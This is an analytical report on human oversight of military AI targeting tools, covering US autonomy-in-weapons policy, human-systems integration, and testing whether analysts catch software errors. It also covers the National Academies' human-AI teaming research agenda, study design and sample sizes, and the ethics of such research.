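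Engineers can use existing guides to apply findings about people to design and testing. The U.S. Air Force's *HSI Requirements Guide* gives advice on wording requirements and includes samples from approved programmes. The Aerospace Corporation's *Human Factors Engineering* lists things to evaluate, including time and accuracy limits and the effects of protective suits and cold-weather clothing.

### Prototypes, screens and training

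A Department of Defense (2023) engineering instruction calls for "frequent and iterative end user validation" of features and usability. The first prototype can be very crude. Someone in the next room could stand in for the software by drawing boxes on recorded video, including some wrong ones. The designers could then compare a screen that shows the box immediately with one that shows it only after the analyst has entered a judgement. If analysts catch more errors with the second screen but take twice as long, the designers will have learned this in a few afternoons. Patriot's developers ran most such trials too late to make changes cheaply.

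The main American rules for the finished screen are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by clearly showing which actions they perform and which the system performs. It must also give feedback on the system's status, and operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Patriot's launcher setting in 2003 would have had trouble meeting the first requirement, because "ready" in effect meant "fire". The imagined tool's screen should show whether a strike request will go ahead if the analyst does nothing, and whether the video has frozen.

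In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, Puscas (2022) considers panels that explain the software's reasoning important, but warns that they add complexity, which can weaken human control. She argues that an interface gives effective control only if it is usable and its operators have adequate training, and that both become harder to achieve as weapons gain autonomy.

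Training needs depend partly on design, because operators need a longer course to learn a confusing screen. The directive requires the armed services to certify that operators have been trained and to review the training periodically. Puscas adds that operators of systems that continue to learn will need additional courses to keep an accurate picture of what the machine does. Errors found in prototype trials of the imagined tool would make good teaching material, and each major update should come with examples of the new version's mistakes.

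### What the American rules cover

President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until 3 September and required a review every year after that. On 23 September, Wood and Hamilton (2026) still described the 2023 review procedure as current in *Winning by the Rules*. The 2023 version therefore appears to still be in force in December 2026.

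That version requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and three to approve them again before fielding. In the second review, they must verify that the interface, training and doctrine have been shown to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the new text for leaving ambiguities in the 2012 version unresolved, including this phrase. Some vagueness is reasonable in a general rule, because a single number would not suit both a ship's gun and a loitering munition. But each programme then has to define "appropriate" for its own weapon, and the obvious way is to set a measurable requirement.

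The imagined tool would not need the senior review, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. The glossary in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an unofficial copy of the directive, counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it finds and prioritises possible targets but an operator decides which to attack. If the army bought the software separately from any weapon, the directive might not apply, because it covers only weapon systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing this gap by treating the chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system.

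Another exemption covers supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden attacks by missiles and other objects. Phalanx would normally qualify, and so would Patriot when it defends a base. The senior review therefore leaves out the kinds of machine that have provided much of the evidence about how supervision fails. This is partly reasonable, because a crew under missile attack has no time to deliberate, and the testing and interface rules still apply to exempt weapons. The exemption for the imagined tool, though, rests on the assumption that the analyst's decision is a real safeguard, which the tests need to establish.

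Little is known about how the review works in practice. In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has said little since about which weapons go through it. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. Congress included a section on notification of these waivers in the defence act for fiscal 2026, which AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* summarises.

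Human-systems integration policy applies much more widely. The Department of War's *Human Systems Integration* lists seven areas that a programme must consider together: human factors engineering, staffing numbers, selection of personnel, training, safety and health, protection and survival, and living conditions. This matters because a problem in one area often has a cheaper solution in another. If analysts check recommendations too slowly, for instance, a better screen may cost less than another analyst on every shift for 20 years. *Human Systems Integration (HSI)*, from the Pentagon's acquisition university (DAU), explains that the programme manager must plan for this early in acquisition. However, even an excellent plan can lead to a poor system, so the policy depends on testable requirements.

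Programmes can track progress with human readiness levels, for which the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, an American professional body, published a standard in 2021. The nine levels match the technology readiness levels that engineers use to judge whether hardware is mature. Roughly, a programme at levels 1 to 3 is studying users and writing requirements, one at levels 4 to 6 is trying prototypes and simulations with people, and one at levels 7 to 9 is testing the complete system with representative users and then monitoring it in service.

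The scale is most useful for exposing a mismatch between progress on a tool's software and progress on the work on its users. If the software is at level 7 but the work on users has only reached level 3, the software is almost ready for the field but nobody has yet watched an analyst use it. The scale's weakness is that a level describes only one version of a system. After an update that changes the kinds of mistake the tool makes, a programme at level 9 may need to repeat work from level 6, but a manager has little incentive to report a lower level.

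### Testing the analyst and the software together

Developers usually test an AI model by itself, on thousands of examples. Helmer, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, and several colleagues argued at a 2024 conference in Seoul that testers should treat the human as part of the system. Their summary, *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024), reports expert opinion and a discussion, with no new experiment. It points out that many systems depend on a person to correct the machine's errors, but testers do not generally check that people can. Testers also often ignore that a person may overrule the machine when it is right.

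A short formula includes both:

Correct decisions = machine accuracy × (1 − share of right answers overruled) + machine error rate × share of errors corrected

Helmer and colleagues suggest that software with 95 percent accuracy could lead to worse decisions than software with 90 percent accuracy if its errors are harder for people to fix. Suppose analysts correct 20 percent of the more accurate software's errors and wrongly overrule 2 percent of its correct answers. The final decision is then correct in 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.20, or 94.1 percent, of cases. If the other software has a clearer screen, so that analysts correct 70 percent of its errors and overrule only 1 percent of its correct answers, the figure is 0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.70, or 96.1 percent. In this example, an army that tested the software without analysts would buy the more accurate software, even though using it leads to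 more wrong decisions.

Testing people takes much longer than testing software. Helmer and colleagues note that most programmes can get tens of participants at best, whereas an AI model may need a huge number of test cases. Under the imagined requirement, analysts must catch 90 percent of wrong recommendations. To show this with 95 percent confidence, they would have to catch 29 in a row, because analysts with a true catch rate of 90 percent would do that less than 5 percent of the time (0.9²⁹ = 0.047). Even analysts who catch 95 percent would usually miss at least one of the 29, so a fair test would have to be longer.

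If the tool is wrong 5 percent of the time, 29 errors will turn up in about 580 recommendations, or 12 hours of work for one analyst. If it is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations, the same test takes 29,000 recommendations and 580 hours. Testing whether people will catch the software's mistakes therefore takes longer as the software improves. The calculation also assumes that every catch is independent, but 29 catches by one careful sergeant are very little evidence of how her colleagues would perform.

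If testers planted errors in half of the recommendations to save time, the analysts would soon notice that the tool was unreliable and check everything. Volunteers are also more alert than people on an ordinary shift, because they know that someone is watching and that the session will end soon. A test like this measures how well people can supervise the tool when they are trying hard, which is worth knowing, but it overstates how well they will do after three months of mostly correct recommendations. A more representative test would use a realistic error rate, take place late in a normal shift, and include people who have used the tool for some time.

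Helmer and colleagues also asked the conference audience what human-centred testing should include. Most agreed that operators should take part in tests under the intended conditions before a system enters use. However, more people disagreed than agreed that such testing should include measuring human performance. Only a fifth of the audience worked mainly in testing, and the summary does not explain the result. Perhaps people feared that testers would blame the soldier for the machine's faults. But testers cannot tell whether a machine's design helps people catch errors without measuring how many they catch.

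### After approval

Armed forces have traditionally tested a weapon at fixed points before handing it to its users. According to Federal News Network, a National Academies study for the US Air Force concluded that this approach suits a bomber much better than software that engineers keep retraining. May Casterline, who co-chaired the study committee, said that testing has to continue as long as the AI is in use. Ilachinski had already objected to a single approval for systems that learn.

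Wood and Hamilton explain why this is difficult. Troops benefit when engineers retrain a model on recent data from the war zone, but even a small change in the data can alter the model's behaviour in ways that are hard to interpret. Testing a new version can take longer than building the next one. If reviewers find a fault late, the developer may also have to repair every version built since.

The 2023 directive requires testing after changes to make sure that a weapon's critical safety features still work. It also requires automated tools such as simulation whenever they are feasible. These tools suit software, because a computer can run 10,000 old test cases overnight, but they are less useful for testing the analyst. Helmer and colleagues want better modelling and simulation for testing people and machines together, but say that nobody can yet do this in a validated way. An update could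 therefore pass every automated test and still make the human check less effective.

Users' habits also change. Suppose analysts learn that the software is nearly always right when it reports more than 90 percent confidence, and they begin approving those recommendations without opening the image. This habit isn't described in any manual and didn't exist during the original tests. Then an update changes how the software calculates confidence, and a reported 90 percent becomes much less reliable. The software may be more accurate overall, but the analysts' shortcut is now dangerous.

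The tool could help catch this by recording how long analysts look at each image, how often they reject a recommendation, and how both change after an update. These records would show habits but not mistakes, since nobody knows at the time which recommendations were wrong. Airport security partly solves this problem by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and checking whether screeners notice. An army could similarly insert recommendations it knows are wrong. It would need a reliable way to remove them before they reached a commander, so that a missed test item never led to a real strike.

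Boardman, a British defence scientist who took part in the Seoul session, said that a system must be tested again, possibly quickly and in the war zone, when its use or surroundings change. He also wanted testers to tell users the results. A short note with each update, such as "This version confuses fuel lorries with launchers in snow", could do this and would help an analyst far more than a certificate of approval.

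### How fast to field

All this takes time, but US policy is to move faster. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink from 94 people to about 45, after an internal review judged some of its work redundant. His January 2026 AI strategy aimed to give the forces new commercial models within 30 days of public release. Testers can run a model on stored examples in a month, but they need longer to see how analysts' habits change.

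On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It does not fully exist yet, and a memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for its initial capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Establishing the command requires legislation, though according to the memo Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

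Vincent reports no deadline for testing with users, but the armed services were to receive instructions by 4 December on career fields for robotics. A robotics career could help operators by keeping them in the job long enough to learn a machine's weaknesses, whereas the Army's routine postings moved Patriot crews on too soon to learn theirs.

Officials argue that delay is dangerous too. When Hegseth issued an order to speed up defences against drones, a spokesperson said that those responsible would not tolerate a "slow-moving bureaucracy" while the threat was developing quickly (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A soldier whose unit is waiting for a perfectly tested anti-drone gun has no protection in the meantime. In NSPM-11, the White House blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and calls for rapid experimentation,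 but it also orders standard testing methods and a training curriculum within 120 days.

Early fielding also gives developers feedback from people doing the real job, which a laboratory cannot provide. The Air Force's DASH events applied the same idea before fielding by having programmers sit beside battle managers. Human factors specialists have asked for early contact with users for decades, so they agree with the officials on this point.

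Users can only report the problems they notice. An analyst will complain about a slow map or a confusing menu, but she won't report a wrong recommendation she approved, because she thinks it was right. Feedback therefore tends to reveal poor usability but miss automation bias, the more dangerous fault in a targeting tool. Early fielding can still reveal this bias if the developers collect data on errors as well as opinions.

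Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned in a 12 June letter to Hegseth that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that host countries might respond by restricting American bases and flights. An enemy could also try to cause such an incident by deceiving a hastily fielded system. Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations, which the current senior review does not cover. His argument about risk is plausible, but he offers no evidence on how much testing would reduce it.

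After the strike on the school in Minab, Palantir modified Maven to re-examine the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation, according to *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. Officials can say this shows that software in service improves within months, whereas Patriot crews were still making the same kinds of errors 14 years after 2003. Critics can reply, more convincingly, that a task analysis would have identified old intelligence as a danger before the war, because checking the age of a record is an ordinary step in the analyst's job. An earlier change might not have saved the school, however, since officials had reportedly ignored alerts already in the platform.

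The cuts at the testing office weaken the officials' case. Under the directive, that office sets standards for realistic testing and for collecting data after a weapon enters service. Fielding weapons early and learning from their use requires more of this work, because testers have to follow every version. About half as many people now oversee a growing number of systems that change more often. Staff numbers alone are not enough to conclude that testing has become worse, and the services do much of it themselves.

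Wood and Hamilton propose a compromise in which armed forces place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that review runs alongside development. An adviser who had served as an analyst could point out in the first month that a tool hides how old its intelligence is. However, companies would decide whether to ask for advice, and an adviser who works closely with a developer may become reluctant to criticise. Advisers would find problems earlier, but they would not replace an independent test with users.

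The army in the example could also field its tool in stages. At first the software would run on live video without showing analysts anything, and testers would compare its recommendations with the analysts' own decisions. Then a few units would see its advice after making their own judgement, and testers would check whether analysts changed or kept that judgement when they should have. Finally, analysts would see the tool's boxes on the screen from the start. Each stage would deliver some of the benefit of early use while limiting the harm from an undiscovered fault. Most of this would be unnecessary for a robot that carries water, which the army could reasonably send to the front and rely on soldiers to report any problems.

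## Which studies are needed, and how should they be run?

A product test shows whether particular users can manage one version of one machine, but research has to produce findings that still hold when the machine changes. The most comprehensive plan for such research is the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), which sets out 57 objectives for the US Air Force. It covers far more than CSET's seven research directions, but is better at naming subjects than at explaining how to study them.

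### Fifty-seven objectives

The Air Force Research Laboratory asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to identify gaps in what is known about people working with AI. A committee of 11 specialists had nine months to answer. Its members included Mary Cummings, who proposed the moral buffer. The committee concentrated on command and control, in which staff use software to sort information and draft plans for operations that combine land, sea, air, space and cyber forces.

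The National Academies excluded human-robot interaction and teaming between crewed and uncrewed aircraft from the committee's task. The agenda therefore suits Maven and the DASH planning tools, but it omits much of what designers of ground robots or uncrewed wingmen need. A 2023 NATO survey covers some of the omitted topics. *Advancing UAS Human Factors* (Geeseman, 2024) reports that the survey's priorities for working with uncrewed aircraft, including swarms, were trust in automation, explainable AI and better mission-planning algorithms.

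The committee sorted its objectives into nine groups:

| Group | Objectives | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Team effectiveness | 4 | Measure how often a system falls short of what its users expect |
| Team processes | 2 | Identify the teamwork skills that people and AI need in joint operations |
| Situation awareness | 7 | Help people detect an enemy's tampering with their information |
| Transparency and explanation | 9 | Find out when to show an explanation so that it does not overload the user |
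| Interaction | 9 | Find out how people can stay aware while supervising a system that acts by itself |
| Trust | 6 | Measure distrust separately from trust |
| Human and AI bias | 5 | Study the errors people make with AI that has learned from very little data |
| Training | 6 | Teach people what to expect of a system |
| Development and testing | 9 | Build testbeds for repeating trials with users whenever the software changes |

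The first example is unusually precise. The National Academies call it the over-promise rate:

Over-promise rate = situations in which the system falls short of expectations ÷ all relevant situations in which people use it

If staff expect a planning tool to handle 50 kinds of task and it fails at 10 of them, its over-promise rate is 20 percent. The supplier could roughly halve this rate by fixing five of these failures or by warning users about them. Unlike an accuracy score, the measure therefore rewards honest advertising. Researchers would have to record expectations before users try the tool, because people who have just seen it fail may say they expected the failure.

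The committee divided the objectives into a near term of one to five years (now almost over), a middle term of six to ten, and a far term of up to fifteen. It did not rank the objectives within each term because it considered them all important and thought it "not possible to fully prioritize them". This gives little guidance to a laboratory that can fund only three studies.

The committee holds that a team is more than the sum of its members. Quandt (2023) makes the deeper criticism that the report offers no theory of what a team needs beyond good interaction between a person and a machine, and no model of how to combine the two. This is a fair point, although one of the 57 objectives is to build models that predict how such teams will perform. Much of the useful work, such as counting how many of a machine's errors people catch, can start without a theory of teams.

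### People as a check on the machine

In the committee's judgement, people and AI together will do better than either alone only if the people can:

1. understand the system and predict what it will do;
2. trust it to an appropriate degree;
3. make accurate decisions using its input;
4. control it in time.

The third condition is harder to meet than it looks because people are not, in the words of a National Academies committee, "independent adjudicators" of a machine's advice. The committee cites a 1995 study in which image analysts using target-recognition software rarely did better than the analysts or the software alone. In a 2005 study, air traffic controllers did better by themselves than with an imperfect system for detecting conflicts between aircraft. The committee's explanation is that people start from the machine's answer and then look for evidence for or against it, so they do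 not form a separate opinion.

Suppose software is wrong in 5 percent of cases and a person working alone is wrong in 10 percent. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 1 case in 200. If seeing the software's wrong answer raises the person's error rate to 50 percent, both are wrong in 1 case in 40, five times as often.

The way advice is presented also affects people's decisions. In a helicopter study that the committee cites, pilots tended to follow a single recommended route even when better ones were available. They were more likely to choose the best route when the display showed several.

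Newer civilian research measured clinicians' diagnostic accuracy both with and without AI, so it could show whether the AI helped or harmed them. Many military experiments have not measured performance without AI. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points, and by about nine points even when explanations were added. Standard AI with explanations raised accuracy by more than four points.

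### The Navy's shorter list

The US Navy held a workshop of 23 experts, with active-duty sailors taking part, to narrow its priorities for human-AI teaming. *Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming for the U.S. Navy* (Wong, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) describes the five that emerged. The two near-term priorities are measures of how well a human-AI team performs and testbeds for studying it. The middle-term priority is to learn how people and AI should share tasks. The far-term priorities are multidisciplinary development teams and AI that tracks the state of its human teammates.

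Starting with measures and testbeds makes sense, because laboratories cannot easily compare results if they measure different things. Leaving mixed development teams until last makes less sense, since the obstacle is largely organisational and the DASH events have already put programmers beside users.

 

Nobody appears to have published a review of progress on each of the 57 objectives. The National Academies returned to the report in a May 2024 webinar, but only in a panel discussion (COSSA, *DBASSE Hosts First Webinar in 2024 Spring Hauser Webinar Series*, 2024). Reviews of the wider field give a rough idea of progress. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found the research still fragmented, with studies often confined to one phase of a team's development or one problem, such as calibrating trust. Kargarnovin and colleagues reviewed 104 empirical studies from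 2015 to 2025. They found a shift since 2020 towards applied, higher-stakes settings and called for more studies that follow people over time where they work.

The US Army has a related long-term aim. According to *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025), its workshops identified "co-learning", in which people and machines learn from each other, as a critical research outcome. Studies of co-learning need to last longer than an afternoon.

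### One adequate study

Suppose researchers want to know whether experienced image analysts catch fewer of a machine's errors as they get used to it, and whether they do better with the machine than without it. A good study could work like this:

1. The researchers recruit serving analysts from several units and randomly assign half of them to use software that labels vehicles in drone footage. The other half work without it.
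2. The footage comes from military exercises, because the army knows where its own vehicles were and can therefore mark every answer.
3. Each analyst works for three hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks, and judges 50 images an hour.
4. The researchers prepare the software's labels in advance and make 1 in 200 wrong, using the kinds of mistake that real models make. They tell the analysts that the software can be wrong, but not how often.
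5. Each analyst with the software has a counterpart without it who judges the same images. The errors fall on different images for different pairs, so the result does not depend on a few odd pictures.

The comparison group shows how hard the images are to judge. If analysts with the software judge 60 percent of the wrongly labelled images correctly, they may have misjudged the other 40 percent because of the label or because the vehicle was under a tree. If analysts without the software get 80 percent of the same images right, the label probably accounts for the 20-point difference. The study also needs correctly labelled images, which show how much the software helps.

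The study needs to run for weeks because habits take time to form. The National Academies cite an experiment in which an AI teammate volunteered less information than human teammates did. Over time, the people working with it also volunteered less, and the team's coordination suffered. First impressions can also last. Wong and colleagues describe a poorly tested Navy prototype that users distrusted immediately. Their use of it did not recover over two weeks, despite several software fixes.

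Realistic test conditions matter for a similar reason. The committee describes an AI system for detecting eye disease that matched specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. A military system might likewise work well on clean footage but fail on the compressed video that reaches a command post.

### Why rare errors need so many trials

At one error in 200, 1,000 recommendations contain about five errors. The number would vary by chance, and could easily be anywhere from one to nine. If the analysts caught four out of five, their catch rate would be 80 percent, but the uncertainty around that figure would make it almost useless:

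| Recommendations | Expected errors | Range for the true catch rate if analysts catch 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 28–99% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 66–90% |
| 60,000 | 300 | 75–84% |

The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated by treating each error as independent. Five errors were too few for the researchers to tell excellent analysts from poor ones.

Detecting a change takes even more data than measuring a single rate. Suppose the catch rate falls from 80 to 70 percent between the first two weeks and the last two. A standard approximation gives the number of errors needed in each period:

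Errors needed = 7.84 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

The 7.84 comes from two conventional choices, a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change. If the software makes one error in every 200 recommendations, the study needs 58,000 recommendations to include 290 errors. One analyst judges 750 images a week, so 40 analysts using the software would judge 60,000 in two weeks and encounter about 300 errors.

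Comparing analysts who have the software with those who don't takes more people. Careful analysts catch many more errors than careless ones, so 300 errors spread over 40 people provide less information than 300 errors spread over 300 people. Each analyst meets about 7.5 errors in two weeks. If the correlation between one analyst's results is 0.1, the usual correction multiplies the number of errors needed by 1 + (7.5 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.65. The study then needs about 480 errors, or 64 analysts, in each group. The correlation matters less when comparing the same analysts early and late, because each person's general level of care largely cancels out.

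The whole study would therefore take 128 analysts a total of 15,360 hours, or roughly eight and a half years of work for one person. This is expensive for an experiment, though it would cost far less than a major weapons programme. The expense explains why so many researchers make the machine fail often and test students for an hour.

An extra group could show whether that shortcut is acceptable. Its software would be wrong once in 20 recommendations, giving 300 errors in 6,000 recommendations. If people caught the same share of errors at both rates, later studies could use the higher error rate, which requires fewer recommendations to produce the same number of errors. Earlier research suggests people would catch a smaller share when errors are rare, but measuring the difference would help researchers interpret decades of existing experiments.

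### Secrecy and access to troops

Wong, Bennett and colleagues (2025), writing from a Navy laboratory, describe the practical difficulties in *Addressing Challenges of Human-AI Teaming Experiments using Naval AI Systems*. Realistic locations can make a scenario classified, and realistic planning tasks can take weeks. Their solution is to write several versions: an open one about disaster relief, a more restricted one in which sailors defend a base with hypothetical ships and aircraft, and a classified one that uses scenarios from Navy schools.

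For some purposes, disaster relief is a reasonable substitute for war, because it involves urgency, poor information and scarce resources. The National Academies committee also suggested using disaster management to study people and AI. Findings about workload may carry over to war, but disaster relief has no enemy trying to deceive the software, so studying trust under enemy deception will need the restricted versions.

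The Navy researchers also rarely have access to enough of the right sailors. They plan to run three sets of experiments nearly in parallel, using college students for large samples, Navy civilians for subject knowledge, and active-duty sailors to check the most promising results. This uses sailors' time well, but the researchers could discard good ideas too early. A dense display that confuses students might suit a sailor who has read similar displays for ten years. Having a few sailors try every version at the start would reduce that risk.

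Armies could also build studies into training. Image analysts already need practice, and if the footage had known answers, instructors could tell them how they did after the study. The Navy writes the code for its two prototypes, so its researchers can record the screen, keystrokes and mouse movements. They could use these records to measure how long people examine each image, which would give them thousands of observations of checking behaviour for every error.

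### The ethics of simulated killing

Analysts in the study above only identify vehicles, so they don't have to simulate killing anyone. This kind of task is enough to study many questions about attention and bias. Research on responsibility or the decision to fire requires participants to take a simulated death seriously, and a more convincing simulation may distress them more.

Some serving personnel will have taken part in real strikes. A participant who approves an attack on a simulated school because researchers planted a false label may feel guilty even after learning that the school did not exist. Researchers should take the same precautions as in simulations of surrender, explain the planted errors soon afterwards, and use the mildest scenario that can answer the research question.

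If a colonel volunteers a unit for a study, a private may not feel free to refuse consent. Researchers can recruit without officers present and keep each person's results from superiors. Keeping results private also improves the data, because analysts who think a promotion board will see their scores are likely to check more carefully than they would on an ordinary shift.

### Results that arrive after the model has gone

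A study might need a year for approval and recruitment, two months for trials and several more for analysis. By then the supplier could have replaced the tested model more than once, especially if the Pentagon meets its aim of fielding new commercial models within 30 days of release.

Preparing the labels in advance partly solves this, because the study then measures how people respond to a certain kind and rate of error, whatever software produces it. The National Academies recommend testbeds with interchangeable parts, so researchers can insert a new algorithm without rebuilding everything. After the large study, a much smaller one could check whether a new model changes the result. The committee wants user testing before every software update, which is realistic only if most tests are short.

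Findings about human limits should last longest. The National Academies list several that researchers have documented over decades: people misunderstand complex automation, lose track of what it is doing, take over slowly, copy its errors and lose skills they no longer practise. A better model may change how often these problems matter, but it does not change human attention or memory. Findings about how one factor affects another should also last, such as how the share of errors people catch falls as errors become rarer, or whether people choose better when given several options instead of one recommendation.

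When a tool is updated, earlier trust scores and lessons on which vehicles it confuses may be out of date, but the teaching method can still be used. Wong and colleagues describe training in which a small group studied examples of an image classifier's correct and incorrect answers and could then predict how it would perform. An instructor could repeat the exercise with new examples for each model.

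The committee's account of AI is now more outdated than its account of people. It described machine learning as simple pattern recognition that could not reason about cause and effect or predict future events. That was reasonable for many image classifiers in 2021, but it does not fit the language models that armed forces now use. The committee expected its list of AI's limits to change.

### Does the research make bad weapons respectable?

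People who want to ban autonomous weapons can object to all of this research. If a study showed that operators catch 90 percent of a weapon's errors, a government could quote that figure against a ban, even though the study would not address whether a machine should select people to kill. Better displays and training may also remove practical obstacles to fielding such weapons.

The origins of the 57 objectives give this objection some force. The Air Force Research Laboratory funded the report, and the National Academies asked the committee to find research opportunities that would "accelerate mission capability development". The committee called its objectives prerequisites for introducing AI safely into critical operations. Its task did not require it to consider whether some uses of AI should be off limits.

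Studies are still needed because many of these machines are already in service, and the people who work with them or live near them are at risk now. Research has also given opponents of autonomous weapons some of their best evidence. The history of the Patriot missile system and the experiments on random advice both show that a person's approval can be a weak safeguard. Without independent studies, governments would have to rely more on manufacturers' assurances. Even a treaty that required human control would need evidence about how much time and information that control takes. A ban on autonomous weapons might not cover targeting software such as Maven.

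This reply is convincing for machines already in service but weaker for weapons that do not yet exist, because research could help create the danger it is supposed to reduce. It also does not address the belief that a machine should never choose whom to kill, however accurate it is, because that belief does not depend on catch rates.

Researchers can make their work harder to misuse by stating in advance which results would count against fielding a system, and by getting the right to publish those results. If the study of image analysts found that the software made them miss twice as many launchers, and the army classified the result and bought the software anyway, the objectors would be right about that study.
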